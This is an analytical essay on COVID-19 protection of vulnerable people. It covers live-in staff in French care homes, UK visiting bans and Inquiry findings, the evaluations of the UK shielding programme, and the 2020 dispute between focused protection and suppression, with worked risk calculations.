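Some French carers lived with the residents instead of coming and going each day. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 Outcomes in French Nursing Homes That Implemented Staff Confinement With Residents* (Belmin et al., 2020) covers 17 homes, with 1,250 residents in total, where staff had volunteered to stay around the clock for more than a week. It compares them with the national survey of about 9,500 facilities.

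| | Homes with live-in staff | All homes surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with a case among residents | 1 of 17 (6%) | 48% |
| Residents with confirmed infection | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Residents who died of COVID-19 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Staff with confirmed or possible infection | about 1.5% | 7.6% |

Chance alone is a poor explanation for this difference. If each of the 17 homes had faced the national risk of 48%, the probability of at most one home having a case would have been about 1 in 4,400.

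Self-selection is a much better explanation, since homes were not assigned to the scheme at random. Staff were unlikely to move into a home that already had an outbreak, whereas the national figures include such homes. Homes that organised live-in shifts probably also had committed managers and were careful in other ways, and some may have been in areas with little infection. If each of these homes had only a 15% risk of cases even without live-in staff, the chance that at most one would have cases would be about 25%. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from staff living in, although the mechanism is plausible and the difference is large.

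The carers left partners and children for weeks, slept in improvised quarters, and had little time away from work. Some British carers did the same, according to *Every Story Matters*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's collection of people's experiences. Few carers with young children or sick relatives could volunteer. A live-in team could protect a home through the worst few weeks, but the first wave in England lasted 23 weeks by the definition Guthrie and colleagues use. Protecting the home for longer would require a second team, with quarantine and tests before each changeover.

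### The harm of isolation

Homes also barred relatives from visiting, in many cases for months. The Inquiry concluded that the bans often led to a significant decline in residents' health and wellbeing, especially among people with dementia (Fox and Pickover, *Matt Hancock’s care home protective ring claim ‘unfounded’, Covid report finds*). Some residents could not understand why their families had stopped coming, and others died without their families there. One daughter told the Inquiry that she was not allowed to touch her mother for ten months, until her mother was dying and no longer conscious.

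A temporary ban on visits was reasonable in March 2020. Homes had no way to test anyone, and one visit a week to each of 50 residents comes to 650 visits in three months, slightly more than the 600 staff working days in the earlier example. But a daughter who sits with her mother is less likely to spread the virus through a home than a carer who washes ten people, and the risk fell as tests became available. The Week's *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* reports that the Inquiry similarly found strict limits necessary at first, but increasingly harmful relative to their benefits later on.

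It is harder to say whether isolation itself killed many residents. Paton points out that deaths certified as due to other causes also peaked in April and May 2020, though he accepts that some were really COVID-19. Guthrie and colleagues report that almost all the excess deaths in the first wave occurred in the 27% of homes that recorded a COVID-19 death. Visiting bans applied in the other homes too, so those homes should also have had many excess deaths if loneliness or neglect had been the main cause. Undiagnosed infection is a more likely explanation for most of these deaths, although care must also have suffered in homes where many staff were ill.

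### What the Inquiry found

On 15 May 2020 Hancock claimed that the government had tried "right from the start" to throw a protective ring around care homes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on the care sector on 20 October 2026, and its chair, Baroness Heather Hallett, called the claim unfounded. She found that all four UK governments were concentrating on hospitals in the crucial weeks of March and early April 2020. She also found that they had no proper plan for social care in a pandemic, although they knew that residents were extremely vulnerable to respiratory viruses.

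Hallett's conclusion on discharges was close to the High Court's. She accepted that hospitals needed the beds but called the missing advice on isolation a "significant omission" (Yeni Şafak, *UK government failures let COVID spread ‘like wildfire’ in care homes*). The Older People's Commissioner for Wales had reached a similar conclusion in August 2020, writing that many of the deaths could have been prevented. John's Campaign, Care Rights UK and the Patients Association (2025) put that judgement before the Inquiry.

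The report's eight recommendations include isolating residents safely after they leave hospital, paying carers who need to self-isolate, and allowing in-person visits except in the gravest circumstances. The first two address ways that evidence supports the virus having entered care homes, and the case for them does not depend on how many outbreaks hospital discharges caused. The government has promised a full response. A solicitor for more than 7,000 bereaved families told the Press Association that the report was a "damp squib" that left too much to a separate commission on social care.

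Hallett also recommended a workforce register, mainly to strengthen care work as a profession. It could help with the data gap too, since in 2020 officials had no list of who worked in which homes and could not trace carers who moved between them. But the register would be voluntary, and agency workers, who move between homes most often, may be the least likely to join.

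## The United Kingdom's shielding programme

Far more people at high risk from COVID-19 lived in ordinary homes than in care homes. In March 2020 the UK's four governments introduced shielding, which asked the people they judged most likely to die of the virus to stay indoors and keep away from everyone, including their own families. Shielding turned each person's home into a refuge, but those shielding still needed hospital care, and the people they lived with still went out to work.

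*Evaluation of the UK's COVID-19 public health policy Shielding* (Snooks, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the Republic of Ireland had a similar policy, called cocooning. Nobody had tested the idea before. The UK's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic did not cover how to find and support people who would have to stay at home.

### The advice

The UK's chief medical officers agreed a first list of conditions on 18 March 2020. The list included organ transplants, certain cancers, severe lung disease, drugs that suppress the immune system, and pregnancy with heart disease. Officials called people with these conditions "clinically extremely vulnerable". Age alone did not qualify anyone, although the government told everyone over 70 to take extra precautions. The National Audit Office's *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* (2021) explains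 that the officers relied on clinical judgement because there was little evidence about the virus.

Ministers announced shielding in England on 22 March, a day before the national lockdown. The letter sent in Wales told people to stay at home for 12 weeks and not to "go out at all" (Evans, Akbari and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of the shielding initiative in Wales (EVITE Immunity)*). At home, they were supposed to spend as little time as possible with others, use separate towels, and either use the kitchen alone or clean everything thoroughly.

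England paused the programme on 1 August 2020. When infections rose again, the government issued for the November and January lockdowns milder advice that allowed people to go out for exercise. Shielding ended across the UK in April 2021.

### Finding people in the records

No system could search every patient's record for a given condition. NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, took two days to produce a first list for England of about 870,000 names, using hospital, maternity and prescription data. The hospital data were seven weeks out of date, so letters went to 30,000 people who had already died. The data also lacked detail about people's conditions, so the list included 126,000 people by mistake.

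Family doctors' records were more precise, but NHS Digital took three weeks to extract them. On 12 April, 420,000 people were added to the list from these records. Another 900,000 were then added, most of them by doctors and hospitals reviewing their own patients. The list settled at 2.2 million people on 7 May, compared with the 1.5 million the government had expected.

This delay mattered because COVID-19 deaths among clinically extremely vulnerable people peaked on 9 April, when the list held only four in ten of the people who would be on it a month later. Some of those not yet listed had already heard from their own doctors, and many were probably being careful anyway. But for most people on the final list, the official letter came too late to prevent the infections that led to that peak.

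A person's chance of being listed also depended on where they lived. Between 12 April and 15 May, the list grew by 15% in Carlisle and by 352% in Hounslow, in west London. In Liverpool, local health managers added about 37,000 people, bringing the list to about a tenth of the city's population. One patient quoted in Clinically Vulnerable Families' *CVF Opening Statement for Module 3* (2024) needed about three weeks and many emails to get on the list, despite having a clear medical reason.

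The last big expansion of the shielding list came in February 2021, when the government used a statistical model, QCovid, to add about 1.7 million people in England. QCovid estimated each adult's risk of dying or needing hospital care. It could combine several moderate risks, such as age, weight, ethnicity and diabetes, whereas the original list was based on single serious conditions. Vaccination had already begun, so the main benefit for many of those added was getting vaccinated sooner.

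### Food, medicine and cost

The programme in England cost £308 million up to 1 August 2020, or about £140 for each person on the list. Two-thirds of the money was spent on food. The first boxes arrived five days after shielding began, and contractors delivered 4.7 million, at roughly £43 each. About 510,000 people on the list received at least one box. Between 79% and 83% were satisfied with the quality and balance of the food, though charities complained that the boxes relied heavily on tomatoes, which are unsuitable for kidney patients.

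Pharmacies and doctors made 2.4 million medicine deliveries, at about £14 each. Councils provided basic care, such as help with bathing and chores, and estimated that they spent £54.4 million supporting people who were shielding.

Bad contact details wasted some of this effort. A call centre tried to reach 1.8 million people who had not registered their needs. It had missing or wrong telephone numbers for about 375,000 of them. Another 440,000 declined to register, some because they mistook the call for a nuisance call. About 90,000 boxes, costing £4.1 million, went to people who had tried to cancel them.

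The health department told the auditors it was confident that shielding had helped, but it could not estimate how many people would have died without it.

### The Welsh matched study

The effect of shielding was easier to study in Wales, where researchers could link nearly everyone's health records. *Did the UK's public health shielding policy protect the clinically extremely vulnerable* (Snooks, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) first compared shielded people with the rest of the population. Known infection rates were almost equal, at 5.9% for shielded people and 5.7% for everyone else, but the shielded group was much older and sicker.

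The 2025 study compared more similar groups. It matched 123,293 shielded people with 120,997 others by age, sex and use of emergency and critical care in the year before the pandemic, and followed both groups for a year. The figures in the last column of the table are adjusted for remaining differences in age, sex and deprivation.

| Outcome within a year | Shielded | Matched group | Difference in odds |
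|---|---|---|---|
| Had a COVID-19 test | 38.6% | 32.9% | 30% higher |
| Tested positive | 6.1% | 6.2% | 3% lower (could be chance) |
| Suspected hospital infection | 1.1% | 0.6% | 68% higher |
| Died of a COVID-19-related cause | 1.1% | 0.8% | 43% higher |
| Died of any cause | 7.0% | 3.5% | 128% higher |

Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that shielding reduced infections or COVID-19 deaths, but this does not prove that shielding had no effect.

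The largest problem is that the two groups were not equally ill, even after matching. Someone with leukaemia or a transplanted kidney may attend clinics every week without needing an emergency department, so matching on emergency care can pair that person with someone much healthier. About 58% of the shielded group were frail to some degree, compared with 42% of the matched group. The gap is clearest in deaths from causes other than COVID-19, which killed 6.0% of the shielded group and 2.7% of the matched group. Shielding itself is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

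Shielded people's existing illnesses could also explain their higher death rate from COVID-19. The shielded and matched groups had almost the same rate of recorded infection, but there were about 18 COVID-19 deaths for every 100 recorded infections in the shielded group and 12 in the matched group. The government had asked these people to shield because they were more likely to die if infected.

Recorded infections are also a weak measure, because the study counted only people who tested positive. Shielded people had more tests, so the study probably found a larger share of their infections. Among people who had a test, 15.7% of the shielded group and 18.9% of the matched group tested positive. This difference may not reflect protection, because hospitals tested many patients without symptoms before routine treatment, which lowers the share who test positive even if infection is equally common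 in both groups.

The matched group was also living under lockdown. In a survey of both groups, 91% of shielded people and 86% of the matched group said they had always strictly avoided contact at the start of the pandemic. The groups differed more in how many people never went out for shopping, leisure or travel, at 60% of shielded people and 28% of the matched group. The study therefore compares strict isolation with ordinary lockdown, so it can't show what would have happened to vulnerable people if the virus had spread freely around them.

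Finally, the researchers followed the matched group from 23 March 2020 but each shielded person only from the date they joined the list, which could be as late as December. An infection in early April therefore did not count against shielding if the person joined the list in May. But people who joined later because of a new cancer diagnosis would have made the shielded group sicker. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

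### Signs that shielding reduced exposure

Some of the Welsh results suggest modest protection. Excluding suspected hospital infections, 5.0% of the shielded group tested positive, about a tenth lower than the 5.6% in the matched group. The true gap may have been wider because shielded people had more tests. Staying at home may have reduced infection in shops and on buses, with the extra hospital infections cancelling out most of the benefit.

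The results for different conditions fit this explanation:

| Group | Tested positive | Odds compared with matched group | Suspected hospital infection | COVID-19-related death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune-suppressing drugs | 5.7% | 9% lower | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Cancer | 5.8% | 5% lower (could be chance) | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Severe lung disease | 6.1% | 7% lower | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Other conditions | 6.6% | 9% higher | 1.1% | 0.9% |
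| Matched group | 6.2% | – | 0.6% | 0.8% |

People on immune-suppressing drugs did best. About 13% of them had an emergency hospital admission during the year, compared with 24% of the cancer patients, so they had fewer chances than the cancer patients to catch the virus on a ward. Their admission rate was much the same as the matched group's.

Snooks and colleagues also review two English studies that found some benefit. Zarif and colleagues compared 77,360 shielded patients with the same number of similar people and found that the shielded group had half the risk of death in the first 12 weeks. Shielding can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The study counted deaths from every cause, so shielding could have halved them only if COVID-19 had caused at least half of all deaths in the comparison group. Doctors may have been less likely to send shielding letters to patients who were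 already dying. Over the next nine weeks, the shielded group's risk was 54% higher than the comparison group's, and it was higher still after shielding ended.

The Liverpool study, by Filipe and colleagues, has a better design because it looked at how each group's death rate changed during waves of infection. The rate rose less among shielded people, and the researchers estimated that shielding had cut the risk of death during waves by 34%. The estimated reduction was 73% in affluent areas but 25% in the poorest, perhaps because richer people had more room to keep apart.

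Some of that effect could come from the method of comparison. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 shielded people and 5 in every 1,000 others would die in a normal period, and a wave kills 5 more in each group. The death rate rises by half in the shielded group and doubles in the other, which could look like 25% protection even though shielding saved nobody. If the Liverpool figures include deaths from other causes, the 34% is probably too high.

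Even a small benefit might have justified the cost. If England's 2.2 million listed people had died of COVID-19 at the Welsh rate of 1.1% in a year, there would have been about 24,000 deaths. Preventing one in 20 of those deaths would have saved about 1,200 lives, at roughly £250,000 each, excluding later costs. None of these studies could reliably detect or rule out an effect of that size.

### Infection in hospital

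The clearest evidence on how the virus reached shielded people comes from Scotland. *Relation of severe COVID-19 in Scotland to transmission-related factors and risk conditions* (McKeigue, McAllister and colleagues, 2021) compared each person who died of COVID-19 or needed critical care with up to ten people of the same age and sex at the same doctor's practice. Counting only severe cases avoided the testing problem, because hospitals or death registrars learned of these patients however rarely they had been tested.

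Among people on the shielding list who did not live in care homes, 45% of the severe cases had been in hospital or at a clinic 5 to 14 days before they fell ill or tested positive, but only 11% of the comparison group had. After adjustment for other differences, a recent hospital visit multiplied the risk of severe COVID-19 by about six.

The researchers converted this into the share of severe cases that hospital visits might explain:

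**share explained = share of cases with a recent visit × (r − 1) ÷ r**

Here r is the factor by which a visit multiplies the risk. With 45% of cases exposed and r equal to 6, the result is about 37%. This is an upper limit, because people who go to hospital are sicker to begin with.

To check whether illness alone explained the link, the researchers looked at the timing of hospital stays across all severe cases. People who had been inpatients only between 5 and 14 days before testing positive had about six times the risk of those who had been inpatients only between 15 and 24 days before. A chronic illness would have been present in both periods, whereas the virus usually takes five or six days to cause symptoms, so infection in hospital is by far the best explanation.

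This evidence also suggests that the Welsh study missed some hospital infections. Official definitions usually count an infection as hospital-acquired only if the patient has already spent at least eight days in hospital. In Scotland, that rule would have covered 57% of the severe cases with a recent inpatient stay, because many patients fell ill soon after arriving or after going home.

Shielded people's risk of infection from outside the home came largely from the health service. Someone who had not been to a shop for two months could still share a ward with infected patients. Among everyone in Scotland living outside care homes, the share of severe cases that might be due to recent hospital visits reached 50% in May 2020 and 65% in December, when hospitals had already had most of a year to improve.

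### Infection at home

Other adults in the household were the second main route of infection. Among people on the Scottish list, living with one other adult raised the risk of severe COVID-19 by 74%, and living with two or more raised it by 152%, while living with children did not raise it. By the same formula, living with other adults accounted for about 18% of severe cases, roughly half the share for hospitals.

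Staying at home offers a shielded person little protection when someone else in the household goes out to work. McKeigue and colleagues cite a Dutch estimate that about half of adults who live with an infected person catch the virus. If another adult in the house has a 10% chance of infection during a wave, the shielded person has about a 5% chance of catching it from them. With three such adults, the chance is about 15%.

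The advice to keep apart at home was meant to reduce infection from other household members, but many people did not or could not follow it. In the Welsh survey, 35% of shielded people said they had never tried to minimise time with others in the household at the start of the pandemic, and 42% had never used a separate bathroom or cleaned a shared one after each use. Some of them may have lived alone and had no reason to. The matched group gave similar answers, so this part of the advice seems to have changed behaviour very little.

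The government paid for the vulnerable person's food but did nothing to help the rest of the household isolate too. A bus driver whose wife was shielding had to choose between his wages and her safety. Paying him to stay at home during the worst weeks would have cost much more than a £43 food box, but it would have kept him from catching the virus at work and infecting her.

The Scottish researchers also tested whether the shielding letters had worked. The first letters went out on 3 April 2020, and if they had reduced infection, the gap in risk between people on the list and healthier people should have narrowed within about two weeks. Instead it widened, from about 5 times the risk at the start of April to 9 times at the start of May. Lockdown was quickly reducing infections among healthy people, while vulnerable people continued to catch the virus in hospital. Most vulnerable people had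 probably also cut their contacts before the letters came, so there was less for the letters to change.

Better protection for everyone on the shielding list would not have prevented most cases of severe illness. Of the 7,217 severe cases outside care homes in the Scottish study, only 22% were in people eligible for shielding. Another 51% were in people with a condition that put them at moderate risk, such as diabetes or heart disease, and 26% were in people with no listed condition. The moderate-risk group had more than twice as many severe cases as the shielding group because it was much larger, even though the risk per person was lower.

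### Who could not comply, and what isolation cost them

In a national survey in May 2020, 94% of people on England's list said they were following the guidance completely or mostly. An online survey in June, cited by McKeigue and colleagues, found that 65% of those who lived alone or with one other person followed the guidance completely, compared with 55% of those who lived with two or more others.

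Money was another obstacle. According to *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations* (Jani, Ho and colleagues, 2021), shielding cost more for people who were self-employed, had insecure contracts or could not work from home, and people in deprived households were less likely to comply. Employees who could not work from home could claim statutory sick pay, but this did not remove the financial obstacle.

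Many people who complied were frightened. In the Welsh survey, 35% of shielded people said they had always felt scared to go outside at the start of the pandemic, about twice the share in the matched group. Shielded people also reported worse physical health and more symptoms of depression. Their scores for anxiety and general mental health were slightly worse, but those differences could have been due to chance.

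It is hard to say how much of this harm came from shielding. The researchers sent out the questionnaires in February 2022, after the programme had ended, and only about a third of people replied. Shielded people were also sicker before the programme began, and serious lung disease can by itself make someone depressed and housebound. The first Welsh evaluation found that shielded people had 76% higher odds of a common mental disorder in doctors' records than the rest of the population, but it adjusted only for age and sex.

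Fear of going out is more directly tied to the advice, since the letters warned people not to leave home at all. But someone with a new kidney had good reason to be scared in April 2020 even without a letter. The researchers did not survey people before the pandemic, so they could not measure how much respondents' health had changed.

### What officials and researchers recommend

The Welsh researchers most strongly recommend controlling infection in hospitals first. They think stopping healthcare workers from spreading infection should take priority over telling vulnerable people to isolate, and that any future shielding programme should go ahead only if hospitals can stop this spread. The Scottish results support this view. Hospitals could start with separate entrances and wards for shielded patients, frequent staff tests, and more treatment at home.

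The National Audit Office concentrated on the list, recommending faster access to health records, accurate telephone numbers, clearer letters and a better understanding of what councils can deliver. The government had already replaced national food deliveries with help from councils by the second lockdown, after its own review found that offering support to almost everyone on the list wasted money.

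In its 2026 report on healthcare, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that another shielding programme would need funding for community pharmacists and their support, according to *Funding will be key to any future shielding programme, Covid Inquiry finds* (Colquhoun, 2026). Pharmacists began delivering medicine before the government paid them to, and the funded service did not start until 9 April 2020, 18 days after ministers told people to stay indoors.

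The list was most useful for vaccination. By the end of the first year, 90% of eligible shielded people in Wales had received at least one dose, compared with 71% of the matched group, and shielded people generally got it at least a week earlier. Vaccination also protected them in hospital and from infection by the people they lived with, which staying indoors could not do.

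## The 2020 dispute over focused protection and broad suppression

By October 2020, infections were rising again across much of Europe and no vaccine was available. Governments had to decide whether to restrict everyone's contacts a second time or concentrate on protecting the people most likely to die. Two groups of scientists published opposing recommendations within two weeks of each other.

### The two statements

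In the *Great Barrington Declaration*, signed on 4 October 2020, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford argued that lockdowns were doing lasting damage. Children were missing vaccinations and school, fewer people were being screened for cancer, and the young and the working class were suffering most. They also said the virus was more than a thousand times as likely to kill the old and infirm as the young. They therefore wanted people at minimal risk to return to normal life at once and build up immunity by catching the virus, while people at high risk got better protection. They called this focused protection.

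*Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Alwan, Burgess and colleagues, 2020), better known as the John Snow Memorandum, appeared in reply in the *Lancet* on 15 October. It called the idea "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". It proposed keeping infections low enough for testing and contact tracing to stop each local outbreak, so that life could return almost to normal until vaccines arrived. It gave Japan, Vietnam and New Zealand as examples. Eighty researchers signed at the start, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Herd immunity in COVID-19 control is a dangerous fallacy*.

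The two sides had more in common than their language suggests. Alwan and colleagues thought special efforts to protect the most vulnerable were essential, as long as they accompanied measures for the whole population. They also accepted that lockdowns harm people, and blamed repeated lockdowns on governments that had not used the first one to set up proper testing and tracing. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much harm lockdowns did, whether vulnerable people could be kept apart from a large epidemic, whether immunity would last, and whether hospitals would cope.

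### Herd immunity

Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic stops growing. The calculation starts from R0, the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects only R0 × (1 − p) others, and this falls below 1 once p passes a threshold:

**herd immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0**

For an R0 of 3, a typical estimate for the virus in 2020, the herd immunity threshold is 67%. The same formula gave the share of Tasmanian devils that a vaccine would have to reach.

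An epidemic continues past the threshold because many people are still infectious at that point. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share who eventually catch the virus, z, satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z). This gives 94% for an R0 of 3 and 80% for an R0 of 2.

These figures are based on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to catch the virus and pass it on. McKeigue (2020), who led the Scottish study of severe cases and had co-signed the declaration, objected to that assumption in a letter he sent to the *Lancet* on 25 October. The people who catch a virus first tend to be the most susceptible and to have the most contacts, so natural infection makes the most likely spreaders immune early and lowers the threshold. Vaccination does not select people in this way. In one standard model, where susceptibility follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation equal to its mean,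 the threshold for an R0 of 3 falls from 67% to 42%. But the size of the effect depends on how much people vary, which was very hard to measure in 2020.

### Shielding during a large epidemic

Focused protection works only if few shielded people catch the virus while it passes through everyone else. Suppose 80% of unshielded people catch it, so that each of them has a 20% chance of escaping. Someone whose shielding cuts exposure by three-quarters faces a quarter of the exposure, and their chance of escaping is 0.2 to the power 0.25, or 67%. The other 33% still catch the virus:

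**share of shielded people who catch the virus = 1 − (1 − share who catch it outside)^(share of exposure that remains)**

If suppression holds infection outside to 10%, the same shielding leaves only 1 − 0.9^0.25, or 2.6%.

| Shielding | 80% catch the virus outside | 10% catch the virus outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% |
| Cuts exposure by half | 55% | 5.1% |
| Cuts exposure by three-quarters | 33% | 2.6% |
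| Cuts exposure by 90% | 15% | 1.0% |

As in the formula for breaches, suppression lowers the outside pressure, shielding lowers the leak rate, and their effects multiply. In the example, suppression cuts a person's exposure about 15-fold and shielding cuts it fourfold, so together they cut it about 61-fold. To get down to 2.6% without suppression, shielding would have to block more than 98% of exposure. Suppression reduces exposure much more than shielding in this example, but better shielding helps at any level of infection. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), therefore went too far when he wrote that the only way to protect the vulnerable was to have less spread.

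A cut of three-quarters may also be optimistic. *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020* (Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that England's shielding programme prevented about 23% of COVID-19 deaths among the people it covered, although it compared them with people who were also living under restrictions.

The calculation assumes that exposures are independent, that the shielded group is too small to change the course of the epidemic, and that shielding works equally well throughout. In a care home, one infected carer can expose everybody, so real infections would be clustered, with many homes untouched and some losing a large share of their residents.

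The most important assumption is that suppression keeps infection at 10% until something else, such as a vaccine, protects people. If 10% of those still uninfected caught the virus every year under suppression, outside exposure would take about 15 years to match that of a single epidemic infecting 80% of people. But nobody could shield or live under restrictions for 15 years, and the declaration's authors were right to ask how suppression was supposed to end.

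### The University of Bath model

Smith, Yates and Ashby (2022), in *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19*, simulated shielding in an imaginary English city of one million people. In the model, 7% of the population is at higher risk, roughly the share that England classed as clinically extremely vulnerable. About a tenth of these people live in 192 care homes of 20, 50 or 100 residents. Everyone starts susceptible and can become exposed, then infectious, then recovered or dead. R0 is 3, and infection kills 5% of higher-risk people and 0.1% of the rest.

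Smith and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times over 600 simulated days. Shielding began on the first day and ended permanently when new cases fell below 60 per 100,000 people per week. In some runs, lower-risk people also halved their contacts during shielding, as many would during a frightening epidemic.

| Scenario | Deaths per 100,000 people | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No shielding | 415 | about 18 times capacity |
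| Shielding 80% effective | 222 | 9.5 times capacity |
| Perfect shielding | 88 | over 10 times capacity |
| 80% effective, others halve their contacts | 321 | probably above capacity |
| Perfect, others halve their contacts | 300 | probably above capacity |

The first three death rates are easy to check by hand. An epidemic with an R0 of 3 infects about 94% of people. If it infects that share of the lower-risk group, who make up 93% of the population, and kills 0.1% of those infected, there are 87 deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population, almost exactly the result for perfect shielding. In England, that would be nearly 50,000 deaths among people whom the strategy would have encouraged to catch the virus. The additional deaths under 80% shielding imply that just under 40% of higher-risk people caught it. The simple formula gives 43% if 94% of lower-risk people are infected and shielding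 cuts exposure by 80%.

When lower-risk people halve their contacts, the results show more deaths, because fewer people catch the virus during the shielding phase and the population never reaches the herd immunity threshold. When shielding ends and everyone returns to normal, a second wave reaches vulnerable people who have no immunity.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that shielding never restarts. A real government would presumably ask vulnerable people to stay at home again when cases rose, though many might be unwilling. McKeigue's letter came 18 months before the model, but his objection to uniform susceptibility applies to it too. Smith and colleagues assume that people within each group are equally susceptible and mix evenly, which makes the modelled epidemic larger than it would be if people varied.

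Most of the other simplifications favour shielding. In the main scenarios, immunity is complete and lifelong and no new variants appear. The death rate stays the same even when hospitals have many times more patients than beds. The assumed 0.1% risk of death for everyone outside the vulnerable group is also low, since Smith and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5% to 0.9% for people aged 45 to 64.

The University of Bath's press release overstated the paper's results. It claimed that, under more realistic assumptions, shielding would have achieved little more protection than an unmitigated epidemic. In the paper, shielding that was 80% effective cut deaths by 47%, and even the scenario with halved contacts had 23% fewer deaths than the epidemic with no shielding or caution. Ashby added that letting the virus spread while shielding the vulnerable was "far worse" than lockdown, but the model does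 not include a lockdown for comparison.

The paper's death rates allow a rough version of that comparison. If suppression held infection to 10% of the whole population and nobody shielded, there would be about 44 deaths per 100,000. If vulnerable people were perfectly shielded and 80% of everyone else were infected, there would be about 74, all among lower-risk people. Combining suppression with imperfect shielding that cut vulnerable people's exposure by three-quarters would reduce the total to about 18. So on these assumptions, even perfect protection of the vulnerable would save fewer lives than suppression alone, as long as suppression held.

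### Whether hospitals would cope

Smith and colleagues assume eight intensive care beds per 100,000 people and an average stay of ten days, so hospitals can admit fewer than one new patient a day per 100,000. With perfect shielding, about 3,470 people per 100,000 catch the virus each day at the peak. Hospitals could keep up only if fewer than one infection in 4,300 needed intensive care. Even when vulnerable people are shielded, a small risk spread over that many cases is therefore enough to fill the beds.

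A slower epidemic would be easier to manage. If infections ran steadily at a tenth of that peak, about 347 a day per 100,000, it would take roughly 190 days to infect 67% of the population. With McKeigue's lower threshold, taken as 42%, it would take about 120 days. Both figures are close to the three to six months the declaration's authors had in mind. But officials would have to keep adjusting restrictions on everyone else to hold infections level for that long, and the declaration called for those people to resume normal life immediately. Without restrictions, an epidemic that doubles every three days would quickly exceed the limit.

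### Keeping vulnerable people apart

Critics complained that the declaration had plenty of detail about reopening but little about protection. The Nation's *Focused Protection, Herd Immunity, and Other Deadly Delusions* described it as light on focused protection. The declaration did recommend that care homes employ staff who were already immune, test other staff and visitors often, and limit staff rotation, and that retired people at home have their groceries delivered.

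Its authors then published a longer list. In *We should focus on protecting the vulnerable from COVID infection* (Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya, 2020), they proposed:

- never sending infected people to care homes, and testing new residents before they arrive;
- rapid tests for relatives who visit older people, and free N95 masks where exposure is unavoidable;
- changes at work for people in their 60s, or paid leave of three to six months with their jobs protected;
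- temporary moves for older people who live with working-age adults, either to an older friend or sibling or, as a last resort, to an empty hotel room.

Most of these are good ideas whatever one thinks of lockdowns, and several would have helped in England that spring. Routine tests for care staff, for instance, address one of the main ways the virus entered homes. Finding immune staff would have been harder. Few care home staff in England had tested positive by early summer, so most homes could not have filled a shift with people known to have recovered.

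According to Science-Based Medicine, a website hostile to the declaration, Bhattacharya later suggested that a delivery service such as DoorDash could feed older people at home. The website ridiculed the idea, but England's shielding programme had managed to deliver food. Preventing infection in hospital and at home was the harder problem.

The three professors called households with several generations "the most formidable challenge". Smith and colleagues report that 74% of clinically extremely vulnerable people in England lived with someone else and 15% lived with a child under 16. If the rest of the household isolates too, fewer people are left to build up immunity. Alwan and colleagues put the vulnerable share at up to 30% of the population in some regions. If another 15% lived with them and also stayed at home, the population would fall short of a 67% immunity threshold even if everyone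 in the remaining 55% caught the virus.

Some scientists shared the declaration's worries about lockdown but would not sign it, for practical reasons. Stefan Baral, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that any loosening of restrictions had to come with easy access to healthcare, paid leave, and housing support for people in crowded family homes (Lenzer, 2020, *Group of UK and US experts argues for "focused protection"*). American workers who called in sick might not be able to feed their families. Bhattacharya replied that he welcomed such criticism and hoped the declaration would start a discussion.

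In written evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, called focused protection "scientifically weak, operationally impractical and ethically difficult". He thought identifying everyone vulnerable and keeping them away from infection was attractive in theory but impossible with a virus that spreads so easily, often from people with few or no symptoms. England's slow start in listing the people who needed to shield supports his practical objection.

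### Would immunity last?

Whitty objected on scientific grounds that focused protection assumes herd immunity always comes eventually. For most of the major diseases he had worked on, it never fully does. People often become immune to severe illness but not to infection. That protects them but not anyone else, and focused protection relies on recovered people not passing the virus on.

In October 2020 nobody could know how long immunity would last, because the virus had been circulating for less than a year. Alwan and colleagues said there was no evidence of lasting protection. McKeigue answered that only a few people among many millions of confirmed cases were known to have caught a second strain, and that falling antibody levels did not prove that people could be reinfected. Both statements fairly described the evidence at the time.

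Later experience supported Whitty's position. The Indian Express' *Who is India-born Dr Jay Bhattacharya* notes that infection did not give lifelong immunity and that people caught the virus repeatedly as new variants emerged. In Smith and colleagues' model, when immunity faded after an average of 240 days, cases surged again after shielding ended and many more vulnerable people died.

McKeigue also argued that it was inconsistent to dismiss herd immunity from infection while expecting it from a vaccine. With 90% uptake and a herd immunity threshold of 75%, a vaccine would need to be at least 84% effective, whereas American regulators had set the standard for success at 50%. He was right that vaccination might not produce herd immunity. But vulnerable people who stayed indoors for six months while others caught the virus would gain no immunity, whereas a vaccine could protect them against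 severe illness without their first having to survive the disease.

### Waiting for a vaccine

The best argument for focused protection in October 2020 was that suppression might have no end. McKeigue pointed out that nobody could guarantee a safe and effective vaccine within months. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya warned that without one, lockdowns for all ages could prolong the epidemic for several years, far longer than older people could protect themselves. With focused protection, they thought the epidemic would probably be over in three to six months. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-signed the declaration, believed that even a successful vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society.

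How much this matters depends on how likely suppression was to hold. Suppose focused protection cuts vulnerable people's exposure by three-quarters for a few months, and 33% of them catch the virus. Under suppression, they must be careful for longer, and they cut their exposure by only half. If suppression holds until a vaccine arrives, 5% of them catch the virus. If it collapses and 80% of other people are infected, 55% of vulnerable people are too. Suppression is better for vulnerable people if its chance of holding is above 44%. If a short, intense programme of focused protection could cut exposure by 90%, that chance would have to be above about 81%.

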